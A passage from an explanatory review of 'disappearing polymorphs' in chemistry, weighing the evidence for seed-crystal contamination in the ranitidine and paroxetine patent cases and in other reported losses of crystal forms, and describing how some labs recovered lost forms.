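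Bučar and colleagues reply that chemists accepted atoms long before anyone saw one. The comparison is partly fair, but chemists eventually had many independent measurements of the size and number of atoms, and nothing comparable exists for stray seeds. The evidence for seeds is the pattern of which crystallisations change, where, and in what order.

### Ranitidine and the Santa Claus argument

Chemists at a Glaxo company developed ranitidine in 1977. The US patent of 1978 gave a short recipe, Example 32, for the hydrochloride salt, and for nearly four years the company scaled up essentially that procedure in its pilot plant. The batch of 15 April 1980 failed a routine infrared test because its spectrum had a sharp peak that nobody had seen before. The next four batches contained increasing amounts of a new crystal form, Form 2. After that, Glaxo's chemists tried hard to make the original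 form, Form 1, by essentially the same process, but failed.

Form 2 was easier to filter and dry, so Glaxo patented it and used it in Zantac, which by 1992 was the world's best-selling drug at $3.44 billion a year. The patent on Form 1 was due to expire in 1995 and the one on Form 2 in 2002, so several generic drug companies hoped to sell Form 1 in the years between. But when they followed Example 32, they got Form 2 almost every time.

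Novopharm, a Canadian generic company, concluded that Glaxo had never made Form 1. On 9 August 1991 it filed an application with the FDA that, according to Boyle (*Glaxo, Inc. v. Novopharm Ltd*, 1993), infringed the Form 2 patent. Novopharm admitted the infringement but argued that the patent was invalid. If Example 32 always gives Form 2, Glaxo had in effect disclosed Form 2 in 1978 and could not patent it later. Patent lawyers call this inherent anticipation, and it applies only if the old recipe inevitably produces the later product. At the trial in August 1993, The Tan Sheet reported, Novopharm had to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence".

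Novopharm's lawyer told the court that six attempts at Example 32 had produced Form 2, and ridiculed Glaxo's explanation that seed crystals had contaminated them. He said the seeds were invisible and undetectable, yet somehow knew when a chemist was running the experiment, and added that "if one believes in Santa Claus we might believe in these seed crystals". A Novopharm witness had searched the chemical literature for "universal seeding" and found only entries about treating weed seeds with fungicide.

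The attempts to reproduce Example 32 had a serious flaw, which emerged in the lawsuits. Essentially everyone had started from commercial Form 2, so it was already present in the lab before the experiment began. Idilko Riss, a Novopharm chemist, ran the recipe in Ontario in the summer of 1991 and found that the product's infrared spectrum matched those of Form 2 and Zantac powder. In cross-examination she faced questions about her use of "free-based" ranitidine, presumably base recovered from the finished salt. According to the Pink Sheet, Novopharm's lawyer answered that Glusker had obtained ranitidine base the same way.

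Glaxo had better evidence than the theory of seeding. The notebooks of David Collin, the first chemist to make the salt, recorded three preparations of Form 1. In 1993 Glaxo had also asked Jack Baldwin, a chemist at Oxford, to test the recipe. Two of his postdoctoral researchers made ranitidine base from scratch, following the original patent, then used it to carry out Example 32 and got Form 1 three times.

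Six preparations were enough to refute the argument that Example 32 inevitably gives Form 2, and they make it very unlikely that Glaxo's early records were wrong. They are weaker evidence for seeding, because the Oxford chemists changed at least two things at once. Their base had never been Form 2, but it was also newly synthesised and had its own impurities, which can affect which form crystallises. A better test of seeding would have been to divide one batch of new base between a laboratory that had handled Form 2 and one that had not.

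The court upheld the Form 2 patents on 17 September 1993, as *Glaxo Inc v. Novopharm Limited* (1996) recounts, and an appeal failed. Novopharm then set about making Form 1, which it had told the court Glaxo never made. Glaxo sued again and argued at the opening of the trial that Novopharm's Form 1 contained detectable Form 2, according to the Pink Sheet's *Novopharm Ranitidine Form 1 Contains Detectable Amounts Form 2, Glaxo Contends*. Judge Boyle ruled on 5 July 1996 that Novopharm had shown it could make Form 1 without infringing, as the Pink Sheet reported in *Novopharm Form 1 Ranitidine Is One Step Closer to Market After Victory*.

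In 1993 Glaxo needed Form 1 to be obtainable and Novopharm needed it not to be, and three years later they had more or less swapped positions. Their claims about seeds therefore deserve little weight compared with the chemists' experimental results.

Seeds of Form 2 matter only while ranitidine is crystallising. Once solid, the two forms can sit side by side more or less indefinitely because neither easily turns into the other. Paroxetine's old form, by contrast, can keep converting in the warehouse.

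### Paroxetine and the batches from Harlow

The Danish company Ferrosan invented paroxetine in the 1970s and licensed it in 1980 to Beecham, which later became SmithKline Beecham. Beecham began making the hydrochloride in 1981 at Harlow in England. The only known crystal form was an anhydrate, with no water bound in its crystals, but it readily absorbed moisture from the air and was awkward to handle. A hemihydrate, which has one water molecule for every two of paroxetine hydrochloride, later displaced it. The two forms differ in composition, so they are not strictly polymorphs. Chemists later found that the "anhydrate" is also a hydrate, with a variable amount of water that it loses and regains very easily.

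Bučar and colleagues write that the hemihydrate appeared at two Beecham sites within a few weeks of each other in late 1984, but the court's dates are further apart. Alan Curzons, a chemist at Beecham's laboratory in Worthing, discovered the hemihydrate in March 1985. The company then found that a batch made at Harlow in December 1984 had also been hemihydrate without anyone noticing. Harlow had been shipping paroxetine to Worthing for experiments, so seeds could easily have travelled in the samples.

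The evidence about when the hemihydrate first existed comes from Posner's judgment and from Bučar and colleagues.

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Ferrosan batch made in 1980, stored in a hot, humid place | No conversion three years later |
| Anhydrate tested in 1982 at 40 °C and 75% humidity | No conversion over several months |
| Harlow batch HP22, late 1984 | No detectable hemihydrate |
| Harlow batch HP23, December 1984, a few weeks after HP22 | Entirely hemihydrate |
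| Harlow batch HP24, January 1985 | Hemihydrate |
| Curzons's batch at Worthing, March 1985 | Hemihydrate, then easy to make from a variety of solvents |
| Some later batches made for Apotex, at 40 °C and 75% humidity | Almost entirely converted within a month |

Apotex, another Canadian generic company, applied in 1998 to sell the anhydrate, whose patent had expired. SmithKline's patent on the hemihydrate ran until 2006 and covered "crystalline paroxetine hydrochloride hemihydrate", with no minimum amount. SmithKline sued, arguing that Apotex's anhydrate would partly turn into hemihydrate. Apotex had extracted hemihydrate from Paxil tablets and made some while developing its product, so its supplier's plant was likely to contain seeds. The tablets would also be compressed and then sprayed with a coating that was 88% water.

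Apotex called seeding "junk science" and argued that nobody understood the mechanism. Posner, who heard the case without a jury in February 2003, called this objection "obviously wrong" because scientists often identify a phenomenon before they can explain it. Newton, for example, could not explain how gravity acted at a distance. Posner accepted that no technique could find tiny crystals in a factory's dust or on a worker's clothes, but thought that a court could infer their presence. He was particularly impressed by how easily Curzons could make the hemihydrate after the first batch, because if one exact combination of steps had produced it, changing the solvent should have made a difference.

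The two stability results at 40 °C and 75% humidity are probably the best evidence in the case. In 1982 the anhydrate survived those conditions for months. After the hemihydrate had appeared, some batches of nominally the same substance did not last a month. Seeds would explain the difference, but the batches came from different manufacturers and may also have differed in purity or moisture content.

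Apotex's expert, Terence Threlfall, testified that the anhydrate and hemihydrate could coexist. If so, early batches might have contained a little hemihydrate that never spread and that nobody could detect, because the methods available in 1985 missed anything below about 5%. Bernstein, testifying for SmithKline, was "absolutely convinced" that no hemihydrate had existed before December 1984. Posner thought such certainty was untenable. He suggested that under ordinary conditions seeds quickly convert a few per cent of the anhydrate, and that conversion then stalls unless heat, humidity or pressure increases.

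The forms differ in water content, which affects whether they can coexist at equilibrium. When two true polymorphs coexist, conversion is merely slow, unless they are at the exact temperature where their stabilities cross. Conversion to the hemihydrate also requires water, about 25 grams per kilogram of dry anhydrate, so it can stop in a sealed package when the air inside becomes too dry. Threlfall's equilibrium is therefore physically possible for paroxetine, but it fits the early batches less well, because the 1980 material had been stored in a humid place and should have had plenty of water available.

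Posner nevertheless found for Apotex. He interpreted the patent as covering only commercially significant amounts of hemihydrate, which an expert had testified meant a "high double digits" percentage. He added that even if the patent covered traces, SmithKline should not win, because it had created the seeds that made it impossible to manufacture the old product without hemihydrate contamination.

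### Whether the old process always made traces

The appeal court also found for Apotex, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the chemistry. In *SmithKline Beecham Corp. v. Apotex Corp.* (2005), Judge Rader wrote for the court and Judge Gajarsa agreed with the result on other grounds. Rader held that SmithKline's patent covered any amount of hemihydrate, even an undetectable trace, so Apotex would infringe it. But in his view, anyone who followed Ferrosan's expired patent would inevitably produce at least traces of hemihydrate. The older patent had therefore disclosed the hemihydrate, and SmithKline's claim to it was invalid.

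Rader noted that undetected hemihydrate might have existed since the 1970s, but he did not find that the old process had always made traces of it, and he held that Apotex did not have to prove that it had. He considered it irrelevant whether anyone could have made pure anhydrate before SmithKline applied for its patent. The important point, in his view, was that the old method "naturally results" in hemihydrate.

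On SmithKline's account, the recipe gave pure anhydrate for years before the first seed appeared, and it gives contaminated anhydrate now because the surroundings have changed, so the word "inevitably" cannot describe the recipe on its own. Newman (2005) made much the same point in *SmithKline Beecham Corp. v. Apotex Corp*, dissenting from the court's refusal to reconsider the issue. She wrote that there was no evidence that hemihydrate existed when Ferrosan applied for its patent in 1975, and that seeds in a factory's air today do not show that there were any then. She called the court's findings of chemical fact "devoid of scientific support".

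The other side also had a reasonable case. The first hemihydrate must have formed without a hemihydrate seed, and as far as anyone knows it formed in the Ferrosan process at Harlow. Clement, Keisler and colleagues relied on that fact in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which advised the Supreme Court not to take the case. SmithKline itself had argued that conversion did not require seeds, and had offered no experiment comparing a plant before and after seeding. Its position was also unfair, because the public is supposed to be free to use an invention once the patent expires, and SmithKline was in effect saying that nobody could use Ferrosan's invention without infringing a newer patent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal.

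Chemically, SmithKline's account is more convincing. One spontaneous appearance in nearly four years of manufacture is consistent with a rare nucleation event and is poor evidence that hemihydrate forms every time. Rader also counted Worthing as a second, probably natural, appearance, whereas Gajarsa thought it likely that a crystal from the December batch had seeded Curzons's laboratory. If traces had been present all along, it is hard to explain why the humid batch from 1980 did not convert, or why HP22 contained no detectable hemihydrate while HP23 contained only hemihydrate. Still, the first crystal may have formed somewhat before December 1984 and gone unnoticed, as the Harlow batches did for several months.

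Bernstein told the court he had claimed only that the anhydrate would very probably convert if seeds and water were present. His opponents had attributed a stronger claim to him, that the anhydrate couldn't be made again, which he said he had never made. A Canadian court took a similar view in a separate paroxetine case. *Form II Anticipation and Obviousness of Crystal Form Patents*, from the law firm Bereskin & Parr, explains that the judge was not convinced that making the anhydrate had become impossible, but doubted the experiments of an expert for the generic company Genpharm because hemihydrate had been in the expert's laboratory.

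### Caffeine and benzoic acid

An experiment with no patent at stake gives cleaner evidence. A cocrystal is a single crystal structure containing two different compounds. Caffeine forms cocrystals with many organic acids, but chemists had repeatedly reported that it does not form one with benzoic acid. Four research groups tried grinding the two powders dry, grinding them with a little liquid, and stirring them as a slurry, but none got the cocrystal.

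The groups then calculated the energies of possible crystal structures and found that a cocrystal with equal numbers of caffeine and benzoic acid molecules should be more stable than the separate ingredients. It was apparently just very slow to nucleate. So they looked for a foreign seed, a crystal of something else with nearly the same structure. A fluorine atom is only slightly larger than a hydrogen atom, and caffeine does crystallise with benzoic acids in which fluorine replaces one or two hydrogens. When the chemists added those crystals as seeds, all four laboratories obtained the caffeine and benzoic acid cocrystal, with the predicted structure.

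Bučar and colleagues report that the cocrystal afterwards kept forming in laboratories that had handled the seeds, even when any remaining contamination was too slight to detect. Either the fluorinated seeds or crystals of the new product could have caused this.

In the ranitidine and paroxetine cases, people had to use company records to reconstruct events years later. Here the chemists knew what they had introduced and when, and they saw the same change in four laboratories. It would be very odd if all four had changed their impurities or technique at just that moment. The lingering seeds are still an inference, though, and Bučar both took part in the experiment and wrote the review. A more rigorous version would give chemists in exposed and unexposed rooms the same jars of caffeine and benzoic acid, without telling them which room was which. The experiment also made a missing crystal easy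 to get without stopping anyone from making an old one, so it did not show a disappearance.

### Other explanations

Impurities are the most serious alternative explanation to seeding. They can slow the growth of some crystal forms more than others, and drugs generally become purer as manufacturers improve their processes. In experiments on the antibacterial drug sulfathiazole, the least stable form persisted when the solution contained 10% (by number of molecules) of a by-product of the drug's synthesis. With 0.5 to 1%, a mixture of four forms appeared, and with 0.01% or none, only the most stable form did. A factory that started making purer sulfathiazole could therefore lose a crystal form without any stray seed.

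But the purity and seeding explanations are compatible. Posner thought that purer material might account for the first appearance of a new form, and seeding for the failure to get the old one back. If purity were the whole explanation, restoring the old impurities should bring back the old form even in a laboratory contaminated with seeds, and moving pure material to a clean laboratory should make no difference. Ritonavir is evidence against this, because Abbott found no correlation between impurities and Form II, and any Form II in the vessel determined which form crystallized.

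An unnoticed change of procedure can also look like a disappearance. Threlfall, the chemist who testified for Apotex, later described more than 2,000 crystallisations of sulfathiazole in which all five known forms came out of nearly every solvent. How he treated the crystals afterwards mattered most. Written recipes often omit such details, and even Collin's three notebook entries for ranitidine differed slightly from one another and from the patent. This is a good reason to doubt a disappearance when one laboratory cannot repeat another's work from a published paragraph, but a weaker one when the same plant runs essentially the same process for years and then cannot repeat its own results. The ranitidine batches contained more Form 2 each time, which looks more like a contaminant building up than a single altered step, although a gradual drift in conditions could produce the same pattern.

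A crystal form that is said to have disappeared may never have existed. Novopharm wrongly claimed this about ranitidine, but chemists still can't say whether the maker of another paroxetine salt, the mesylate, lost a crystal form or published faulty data. A claimed disappearance is much more credible when someone has kept a sample of the old form or made it again.

### Why the whole world is not seeded

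Lawyers in these cases sometimes stretched the seeding claim into "universal seeding", the idea that once a new form exists, its seeds are everywhere. Dunitz and Bernstein had already called this "obviously absurd" if taken literally, in a footnote to their 1995 review. They calculated that one seed for every star in the universe would take about 100 kilograms of a compound with a molecular weight of 100. Popular accounts still repeat the idea, usually by claiming that the Earth's atmosphere is now full of paroxetine hemihydrate. Gajarsa came close to endorsing universal seeding, writing that seeds "frequently permeate all parts of the globe".

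The footnote is amusing but weak as an argument, because 100 kilograms is not very much. About three grams of paroxetine hydrochloride would provide one seed of ten million molecules for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The difficulty is spreading the seeds and keeping them intact. Most of the drug ends up inside patients, and tiny crystals of a soluble salt will not last long in rain or damp air. Any that remain still have to fall into a particular vessel while the solution in it is supersaturated.

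Posner rejected the idea too. He wrote that seeds do not travel great distances under their own power, and that a building will not be seeded unless somebody carries them in on clothing or in a sample. Bernstein had told him that if Apotex built a plant in Antarctica and a depressed worker dropped a Paxil tablet on the floor, the plant might never make pure anhydrate again. The example shows how easily one building could become contaminated, but somebody still has to bring the tablet. Bučar and colleagues say that in the real outbreaks that spread over long distances, investigators could trace the source from one affected site to the next. The visiting scientists are a plausible but unproven source for the ritonavir plant in Italy.

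Ranitidine provides the most direct test of worldwide seeding. By 1993 chemists had been making Form 2 for thirteen years, and patients around the world were taking it in the best-selling drug on the market. If any drug had seeded the planet, it should have been this one, yet Baldwin's researchers made Form 1 in Oxford three times that year. Generic companies soon proposed to sell it. Novopharm won its ruling on Form 1 in 1996, and Boehringer Ingelheim had applied to market Form 1 tablets in April 1995, according to the District of Connecticut's *Glaxo Inc. v. Boehringer Ingelheim Corp* (1996).

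Nobody presented an equivalent test for paroxetine at the American trial. Posner was sure that unseeded facilities had existed in the United States in 1985, but neither he nor the appeal judges knew whether a manufacturer could still build one and make pure anhydrate in it.

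## Other reported cases and how strong each one is

Ranitidine and paroxetine hydrochloride left unusually full records because companies had to defend their laboratory work in court. Most other reported disappearances rest on a few paragraphs, often by the chemists who lost the crystal. Four questions help in judging them:

1. Did anyone characterise the old form well enough to show that it existed?
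2. Did chemists repeat the same procedure on the same kind of starting material?
3. Was the new form more stable?
4. Did anyone test for contamination, or only infer it from the outcome?

Faulty data, new impurities or a changed procedure can make a polymorph seem to have disappeared. Only a more stable form can displace an old one in the way described earlier.

### DMP 543 and LAB687

DuPont developed DMP 543 as a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. According to Bučar and colleagues, the chemists made 17 polymorphs and recorded an X-ray powder pattern for each, but apparently identical recrystallisations did not always give the same polymorph. A mixture of ethyl acetate and heptane then seemed reliable, but the first process batch was an eighteenth form. The chemists worried that a solvent mixture would be hard to reproduce, so they switched to isopropanol alone, which reliably gave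 a high yield of a nineteenth form. They called it Form A and chose it for development.

The chemists made the second batch with a refined synthesis, which they began at Deepwater, New Jersey, and finished at the Merck Frosst Centre in Dorval, Quebec. One recrystallisation from isopropanol brought the drug to 98.5% purity, the minimum for clinical trials. Another produced a twentieth form, Form B. They recrystallised Form B three more times with added seeds of Form A and got Form B each time. Very soon afterwards, Deepwater could make only Form B as well, and DuPont never made Form A again.

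This is one of the strongest cases outside the courts. Form A had a reliable recipe, and thermal analysis indicated that Form B was the most stable polymorph. The Quebec results are weak evidence on their own, because the refined synthesis may have changed the impurities, and the three seeded attempts started from Form B, so any undissolved speck could have caused Form B to crystallise again. The loss at Deepwater is harder to explain without seeds. But Bučar and colleagues do not say whether the chemists there used drug from the original synthesis or the refined one. If they used the refined drug, its purity could explain the results at both sites. Recrystallising some of the first batch at Deepwater would have helped to settle this, since seeds should turn old material into Form B too.

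Novartis lost forms of one compound twice. LAB687 was a candidate drug for lowering cholesterol and other blood fats, and its original synthesis gave Form B. A different route gave Form A, and a screen that started from a 98.9% pure batch of A found Form C. After that, nobody could reproduce B. Forms A and C had similar solubility and stability, but C filtered and flowed better, so Novartis chose it. When the chemists scaled up the process for C to several kilograms, Form D appeared, and they could no longer make A or C.

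Changes in the synthesis make both losses harder to interpret. Forms B and A came from different routes. By the time Form D appeared, Novartis had adopted a more efficient route to one of the intermediates, and this route left a urea by-product that the others did not. The chemists suspected that the by-product had triggered Form D, but they found no direct correlation.

Drug made by an older route should still crystallise as C if Form D needs the by-product every time, but should now give D if the by-product only helped the first crystal of D to form. Bučar and colleagues don't report this test, or say how stable B and D were relative to the other forms. Losing forms twice in one project is striking, but the evidence for seeds is weaker here than for DMP 543.

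### Rotigotine

The Belgian company UCB sold rotigotine, a drug for Parkinson's disease, as a skin patch called Neupro, which the FDA approved in 2007. In 2008, snow-like crystals began to appear in the patches. They were Form II, a more stable polymorph of the drug. Chemists had worked with rotigotine since the 1980s without seeing a second form.

UCB kept supplying Europe by recalling certain batches and replacing them with patches that it refrigerated straight after manufacture. Pharmacists and patients had to keep their stocks cold too. In the United States, Neupro went off the market until the FDA approved a new formulation in 2012 that needed no refrigeration. According to Bučar and colleagues, Form II had not reduced the drug's efficacy.

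Abbott had given patients the opposite advice about liquid ritonavir, telling them not to refrigerate it. Cooling usually makes a drug less soluble, which encourages crystals to form, but it also slows the molecules down, which hinders crystallization. In a patch, where molecules already move slowly, the slowing presumably matters more.

Chemists have determined the crystal structures of both forms of rotigotine, so both certainly exist. It is much less clear that Form I disappeared, because Bučar and colleagues describe no failed attempt to crystallise it after 2008. They do not know where Form II came from, but suggest that some event or impurity in the patch or the drug triggered it. Rotigotine is a good example of a late-appearing polymorph and the trouble one can cause, but it is weak evidence that an old form became unobtainable.

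### Forms that may never have existed

After the success of paroxetine hydrochloride, other companies looked for different salts of the drug. In the mid-1990s the Dutch company Synthon and SmithKline Beecham independently made the mesylate salt. Synthon obtained a US patent in February 1999, and SmithKline Beecham obtained one in May 2000. The patents describe similar procedures but give different infrared spectra, which suggests two crystal forms. Every reported synthesis since Synthon's patent has given SmithKline Beecham's spectrum, so either Synthon's form disappeared or Synthon's data were wrong.

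The infrared spectra clearly differ. SmithKline Beecham's main claim lists eight infrared peaks, each with a tolerance of 4 cm⁻¹. None of the 18 peaks in Synthon's patent falls within that tolerance of any of the eight, and the closest are 7 cm⁻¹ away. The melting points, however, overlap, at 142 to 144 °C for Synthon's product and 143 to 146 °C for SmithKline Beecham's. Synthon's patent contains no X-ray powder pattern, which could have confirmed a separate form. Its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data can't distinguish crystal forms because they were measured in solution, where the crystal no longer exists.

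The lawsuits did not resolve the chemistry. The parties settled the American case in 2003. Synthon won in the House of Lords in 2005 and also got the European patent revoked, but Bučar and colleagues see no legal consensus on what had happened. An error seems at least as likely as a disappearance, because only one list of peaks distinguishes the supposed lost form.

Auranofin, a gold compound once widely used for rheumatoid arthritis, raises the same doubt. Older papers mention a more soluble form B, which supposedly crystallises from cyclohexane and ethyl acetate. Ziemniak, Trzybiński and colleagues (2025), in *Crystal structure and polymorphic forms of auranofin revisited*, tried that recipe and got only the familiar form A. They varied the solvents, containers and temperature, searched bulk samples for traces of B, and worked in rooms where nobody had ever stored auranofin, but still found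 only form A.

They call this a typical disappearing polymorph, which overstates the evidence. Only limited NMR and calorimetric data support the existence of form B. The failure in fresh rooms is also only weak evidence against seeding as the explanation, because the auranofin the chemists had to bring with them could have carried seeds of form A. The same problem undermined the ranitidine experiments.

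### Sugars and other cases from an old letter

Many of the classic examples come from *Unusual crystallization behaviour* (Woodard and McCrone, 1975), a one-page letter to a crystallography journal. Woodard and McCrone had run into the problem with the antibiotic ampicillin and asked colleagues for similar cases. They list about a dozen, most in a sentence or two.

Xylitol, now a common sweetener, is one of the stronger cases. Chemists first made it in 1891 and thought it was a liquid until about 1941, when crystals melting at 61 °C appeared. Another group reproduced those experiments, but further recrystallisation gave a form that melts at 94 °C, and later attempts to make the 61 °C form failed. The two forms are true polymorphs. A sample of the 61 °C form also changed into the 94 °C form within days of exposure to the air in a laboratory that had already made the 94 °C form. That fits seeding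 well, although the 61 °C form absorbs moisture, which would have made it easier for molecules to rearrange once a seed arrived.

Melibiose, another sugar, crystallised in 1902 as a dihydrate melting at 83 °C. When chemists later repeated the method, they got a monohydrate melting at about 180 °C. The two crystals are not polymorphs, because they contain different amounts of water and their sugar molecules differ in the arrangement around one carbon atom (α in one, β in the other). The α and β molecules easily turn into each other in solution, so a seed of one crystal can still use up the material for the other. Mannose has a similar α and β pair. In ampicillin and in ethylenediamine tartrate, a material for electrical devices, a hydrate or water-free crystal gave way to a different hydrate. The tartrate's new form spread to a second factory many miles away.

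Some of the letter's examples are first crystallisations rather than lost forms. Fructose and turanose were syrups until somebody crystallised them, after which other laboratories could do it too. Woodard and McCrone quote a colleague who pictured the wind carrying seed crystals across the earth. Purer samples and a published recipe would also have helped.

The case of 10-methylbenzochrysene, a less familiar compound in the letter, comes closer to an experiment because the seeding was deliberate. A chemist named Bavin had made crystals that melted at 115 to 116 °C. After he seeded the compound with a form from elsewhere that melted at 150 °C, he never obtained the lower-melting form again. But this is one chemist's experience, and only a melting point identifies the old form.

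Different melting points don't always mean different crystal structures. Acetaldehyde phenylhydrazone seemed to have two melting points, a puzzle that Terry Threlfall, who had testified for Apotex, helped to solve. Physics Today's *the mysterious crystal that melts at two different temperatures* attributes the difference to traces of acid or alkali, as little as a thousandth of a molar equivalent, with no detectable change in the crystal structure. Several of the old sugar cases would therefore be more convincing with an X-ray pattern of the lost form.

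### Cases since 2016

The organic semiconductor described earlier, ditBuC6-BTBT, is probably the best recent case. *Polymorph Screening and Investigation of Charge Transport of ditBuC6-BTBT* reports two forms, I and Ia, that became very difficult to crystallise once the more stable Form II existed. The chemists solved the structure of Ia, though from poor crystals, and measured the dimensions of the repeating unit in Form I. They did not compare exposed and unexposed laboratories.

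*Polymorphism in Cannabinol Piperazine Cocrystals* describes a similar change in a cocrystal of cannabinol, a compound from cannabis. The chemists made it by grinding the ingredients in a ball mill. Their first runs gave Form I, but later Form III dominated under nearly all the conditions they tried. They consider Form III more stable because it had the strongest calculated interactions between molecules and better hydrogen bonds. Seeds could plausibly survive in the milling equipment between runs, so repeating the work with new jars and balls would be a fairly easy test.

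Other recent papers add less than their titles suggest. *Implications of the multi-minima character of molecular crystal phases* (2025) is a computational study of a crystal form that chemists first described in 1973. *Disappeared supramolecular isomer reappears with perylene guest* is about a network of metal atoms and organic molecules, whose alternative arrangements are not strictly polymorphs.

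Lists of product recalls need similar care. *Comprehensive Investigation of Polymorphic Stability and Phase Transformation Kinetics in Tegoprazan* lists a 2024 recall of the transplant drug cyclosporine after crystals appeared in bottles of an oral solution. A drug can crystallise out of solution without any older crystal form becoming unobtainable. The paper also includes paroxetine hydrochloride hemihydrate among drugs recalled because of a change of form. That recall was not the hemihydrate's original displacement of the older form, because Paxil already contained the hemihydrate when it launched in 1993.

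A real change in a laboratory's results can have a more ordinary cause than seed crystals. Trimesic acid forms layers one molecule thick on surfaces, and these layers seemed to switch between arrangements spontaneously. Researchers traced the switching to small amounts of water in stored solvents, according to an item in Chemistry World's *All Polymorph articles*.

### What gets recorded

Chemists have little reason to write about two crystal forms that cause no trouble, but a company that loses a form may have to explain the loss to regulators, patients or a judge. *The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field*, a 2022 review, notes that the wider community became aware of the danger only after major incidents had hit the industry. *Toward Routine CSP of Pharmaceuticals* (2025) adds that crystal forms are often litigated because each form can have its own patent. Journalists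 then pick the most dramatic cases. The introduction to Chemistry World's 2026 feature *The curious case of disappearing polymorphs* previews billion-dollar lawsuits and crystallographers' beards, which in chemists' folklore carry seed crystals from one laboratory to another.

Coexisting forms are easy to find when chemists look for them. The heartburn drug famotidine, sold as Pepcid, contains the metastable Form B, which dissolves faster and is easier to manufacture than the slightly more stable Form A. *The Acridine Polymorph Landscape* (2026) describes eight forms of acridine, some of which grow side by side from the same melt. *A hidden bulk polymorph governs charge transport dimensionality in an organic semiconductor* (2026) reports stable and metastable forms of the semiconductor DNTT in the same powder.

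Sometimes nobody notices a second form. *BEST-CSP Benchmark Study of Polymorphs I and II of Sulfamerazine* estimates that a commercial sample of this antibacterial drug contained about 20% of the little-known Form V. The melting points of Forms V and I are the same within measurement error, and only a high-quality X-ray powder pattern can distinguish the two. The starting material in a 1998 study already showed signs of Form V. A form that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been present for years, as Apotex's expert suggested about paroxetine.

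Selective reporting could make the loss of a crystal form look much more common than it is. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 compounds each have two known forms, and that 20 of the compounds lose one. If chemists publish half of the losses but remark on only 1% of the uneventful cases, the literature will contain 10 losses and about 10 cases of coexistence. A reader would conclude that about half of such compounds lose a form, when the true figure is 2%.

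The published record also leaves out some real losses. Companies abandon many drug candidates and seldom gain anything by publishing the crystallisation problems they had. Even the paroxetine mesylate dispute, which reached the House of Lords, had not appeared in the scientific literature before Bučar and colleagues described it. The published cases are therefore good evidence that polymorphs disappear, but we can't estimate how often this happens by counting them.

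Harmful changes are also more likely to be reported, although a new form can be an improvement. The newer forms of ranitidine and paroxetine hydrochloride were easier to handle. DuPont chose Form B of DMP 543 for production because it was the most stable. In each of these cases, the chemists lost control of the process, but the company preferred the resulting form.

The table applies the four questions to the main cases in this section.

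| Lost form | Well characterised? | Same procedure? | New form more stable? | Contamination | Evidence of disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMP 543, Form A | Yes | Same solvent, refined synthesis | Yes | Inferred | Strong |
| ditBuC6-BTBT, Forms I and Ia | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Inferred | Strong |
| Xylitol, 61 °C form | Melting point | Roughly | Yes | Inferred, with some direct support | Fairly strong |
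| LAB687, Form B, then A and C | Apparently | Synthesis changed | Not reported | Inferred; impurity suspected | Moderate |
| Cannabinol–piperazine, Form I | Yes | Yes | Probably | Inferred | Moderate |
| Melibiose, β dihydrate (not a polymorph) | Melting point | Yes | Probably | Inferred | Moderate |
| 10-Methylbenzochrysene, lower-melting form | Melting point | Unclear | Probably | Seeds added on purpose | Moderate |
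| Rotigotine, Form I | Yes | No failed attempt reported | Yes | Not tested | Weak |
| Paroxetine mesylate, Synthon's form | One infrared spectrum | Similar | Unknown | Not tested | Doubtful |
| Auranofin, form B | Barely | Yes | Unknown | Fresh rooms made no difference | Doubtful |

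## Getting the old form back, or doing without it

Dunitz and Bernstein ended their 1995 review by saying that it is "always" possible to make a lost crystal form again, once someone finds the right conditions. There is good physical reason to believe them, because a form that chemists have made and measured is a possible arrangement of the molecules, and it remains possible after a more stable one appears. But the claim is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can attribute any failure to not having found the right conditions. It also leaves out the effort and expense of recovering a form, and DuPont, for example, never made Form A of DMP 543 again.

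A company that loses a crystal form can remove the seeds of the new one, make the old form despite them, or change the product to work with the new form. Abbott tried all three with ritonavir, and changing the product brought the capsules back.

### Cleaning up or moving out

In 1972 Bernstein crystallised a dimethyl derivative of benzylideneaniline, a fairly simple organic compound, and got a form that other chemists had reported about four years earlier. A few months later the crystals had deteriorated, so he recrystallised the compound from ethanol, the same solvent as before, and got a new polymorph. Two years of further syntheses and recrystallisations produced a third polymorph but never the first.

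His group then moved to a new laboratory a few kilometres away. According to Bučar and colleagues, the group hired a new student by telephone and told her to use newly bought reagents and unused glassware there. She made the original form on her first attempt.

The recovery was complete, but the building, reagents, glassware and chemist had all changed at once. Seeds in the old laboratory are a likely explanation for the two years of failure, though an impurity in the old reagents could also have caused it. Anyone wanting to repeat the recovery would have to copy all four changes.

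Nielsen and Borka found a cheaper way to recover a lost form. Their crystals, which combined the local anaesthetic benzocaine with picric acid, served as a reference standard for drug testing in the 1960s. Drying a form that melted at 132 °C for an hour or more at 105 °C turned it into one that melted at 162 to 163 °C, and after that the chemists could no longer make the first form. They threw out every sample, washed the equipment and benches, and waited 8 to 12 days. The low-melting form then crystallised again, and they repeated the recovery several times.

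This is better evidence than Bernstein's move, because the old form came back each time they cleaned the same laboratory. But Nielsen and Borka mentioned it only as a curiosity, and the wait is unexplained. Perhaps the dust had to settle. A crystal 0.2 micrometres across, at a typical density, takes about twelve days to fall three metres through still air. The match with the wait may well be luck, since no working laboratory has still air.

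Bernstein and colleagues returned to this system in 1999 and avoided the problem by making the low-melting form first, from water at 80 °C, before any seeds of the other form existed in their experiment. They chose 80 °C because microscopy suggested that the low-melting form was stable above that temperature. This finding is hard to reconcile with Nielsen and Borka's result, in which the same form converted at 105 °C.

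By contrast, cleaning failed on every line Abbott rebuilt. Lichter told the patient advocates that the company also visited firms around the world that fill hard capsules, hoping to buy capacity at a site free of Form II. This was Bernstein's remedy on an industrial scale, but a clean site would not have helped for long if the bulk drug carried seeds of Form II.

Abbott also had a harder task than the benzocaine chemists, who could discard everything and stop work for ten days. Abbott had tens of thousands of patients to supply. The filling of a Norvir capsule also had to stay free of seeds until a patient swallowed it, whereas a flask needs to stay free of them only until the crystals are removed.

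### Winning the race

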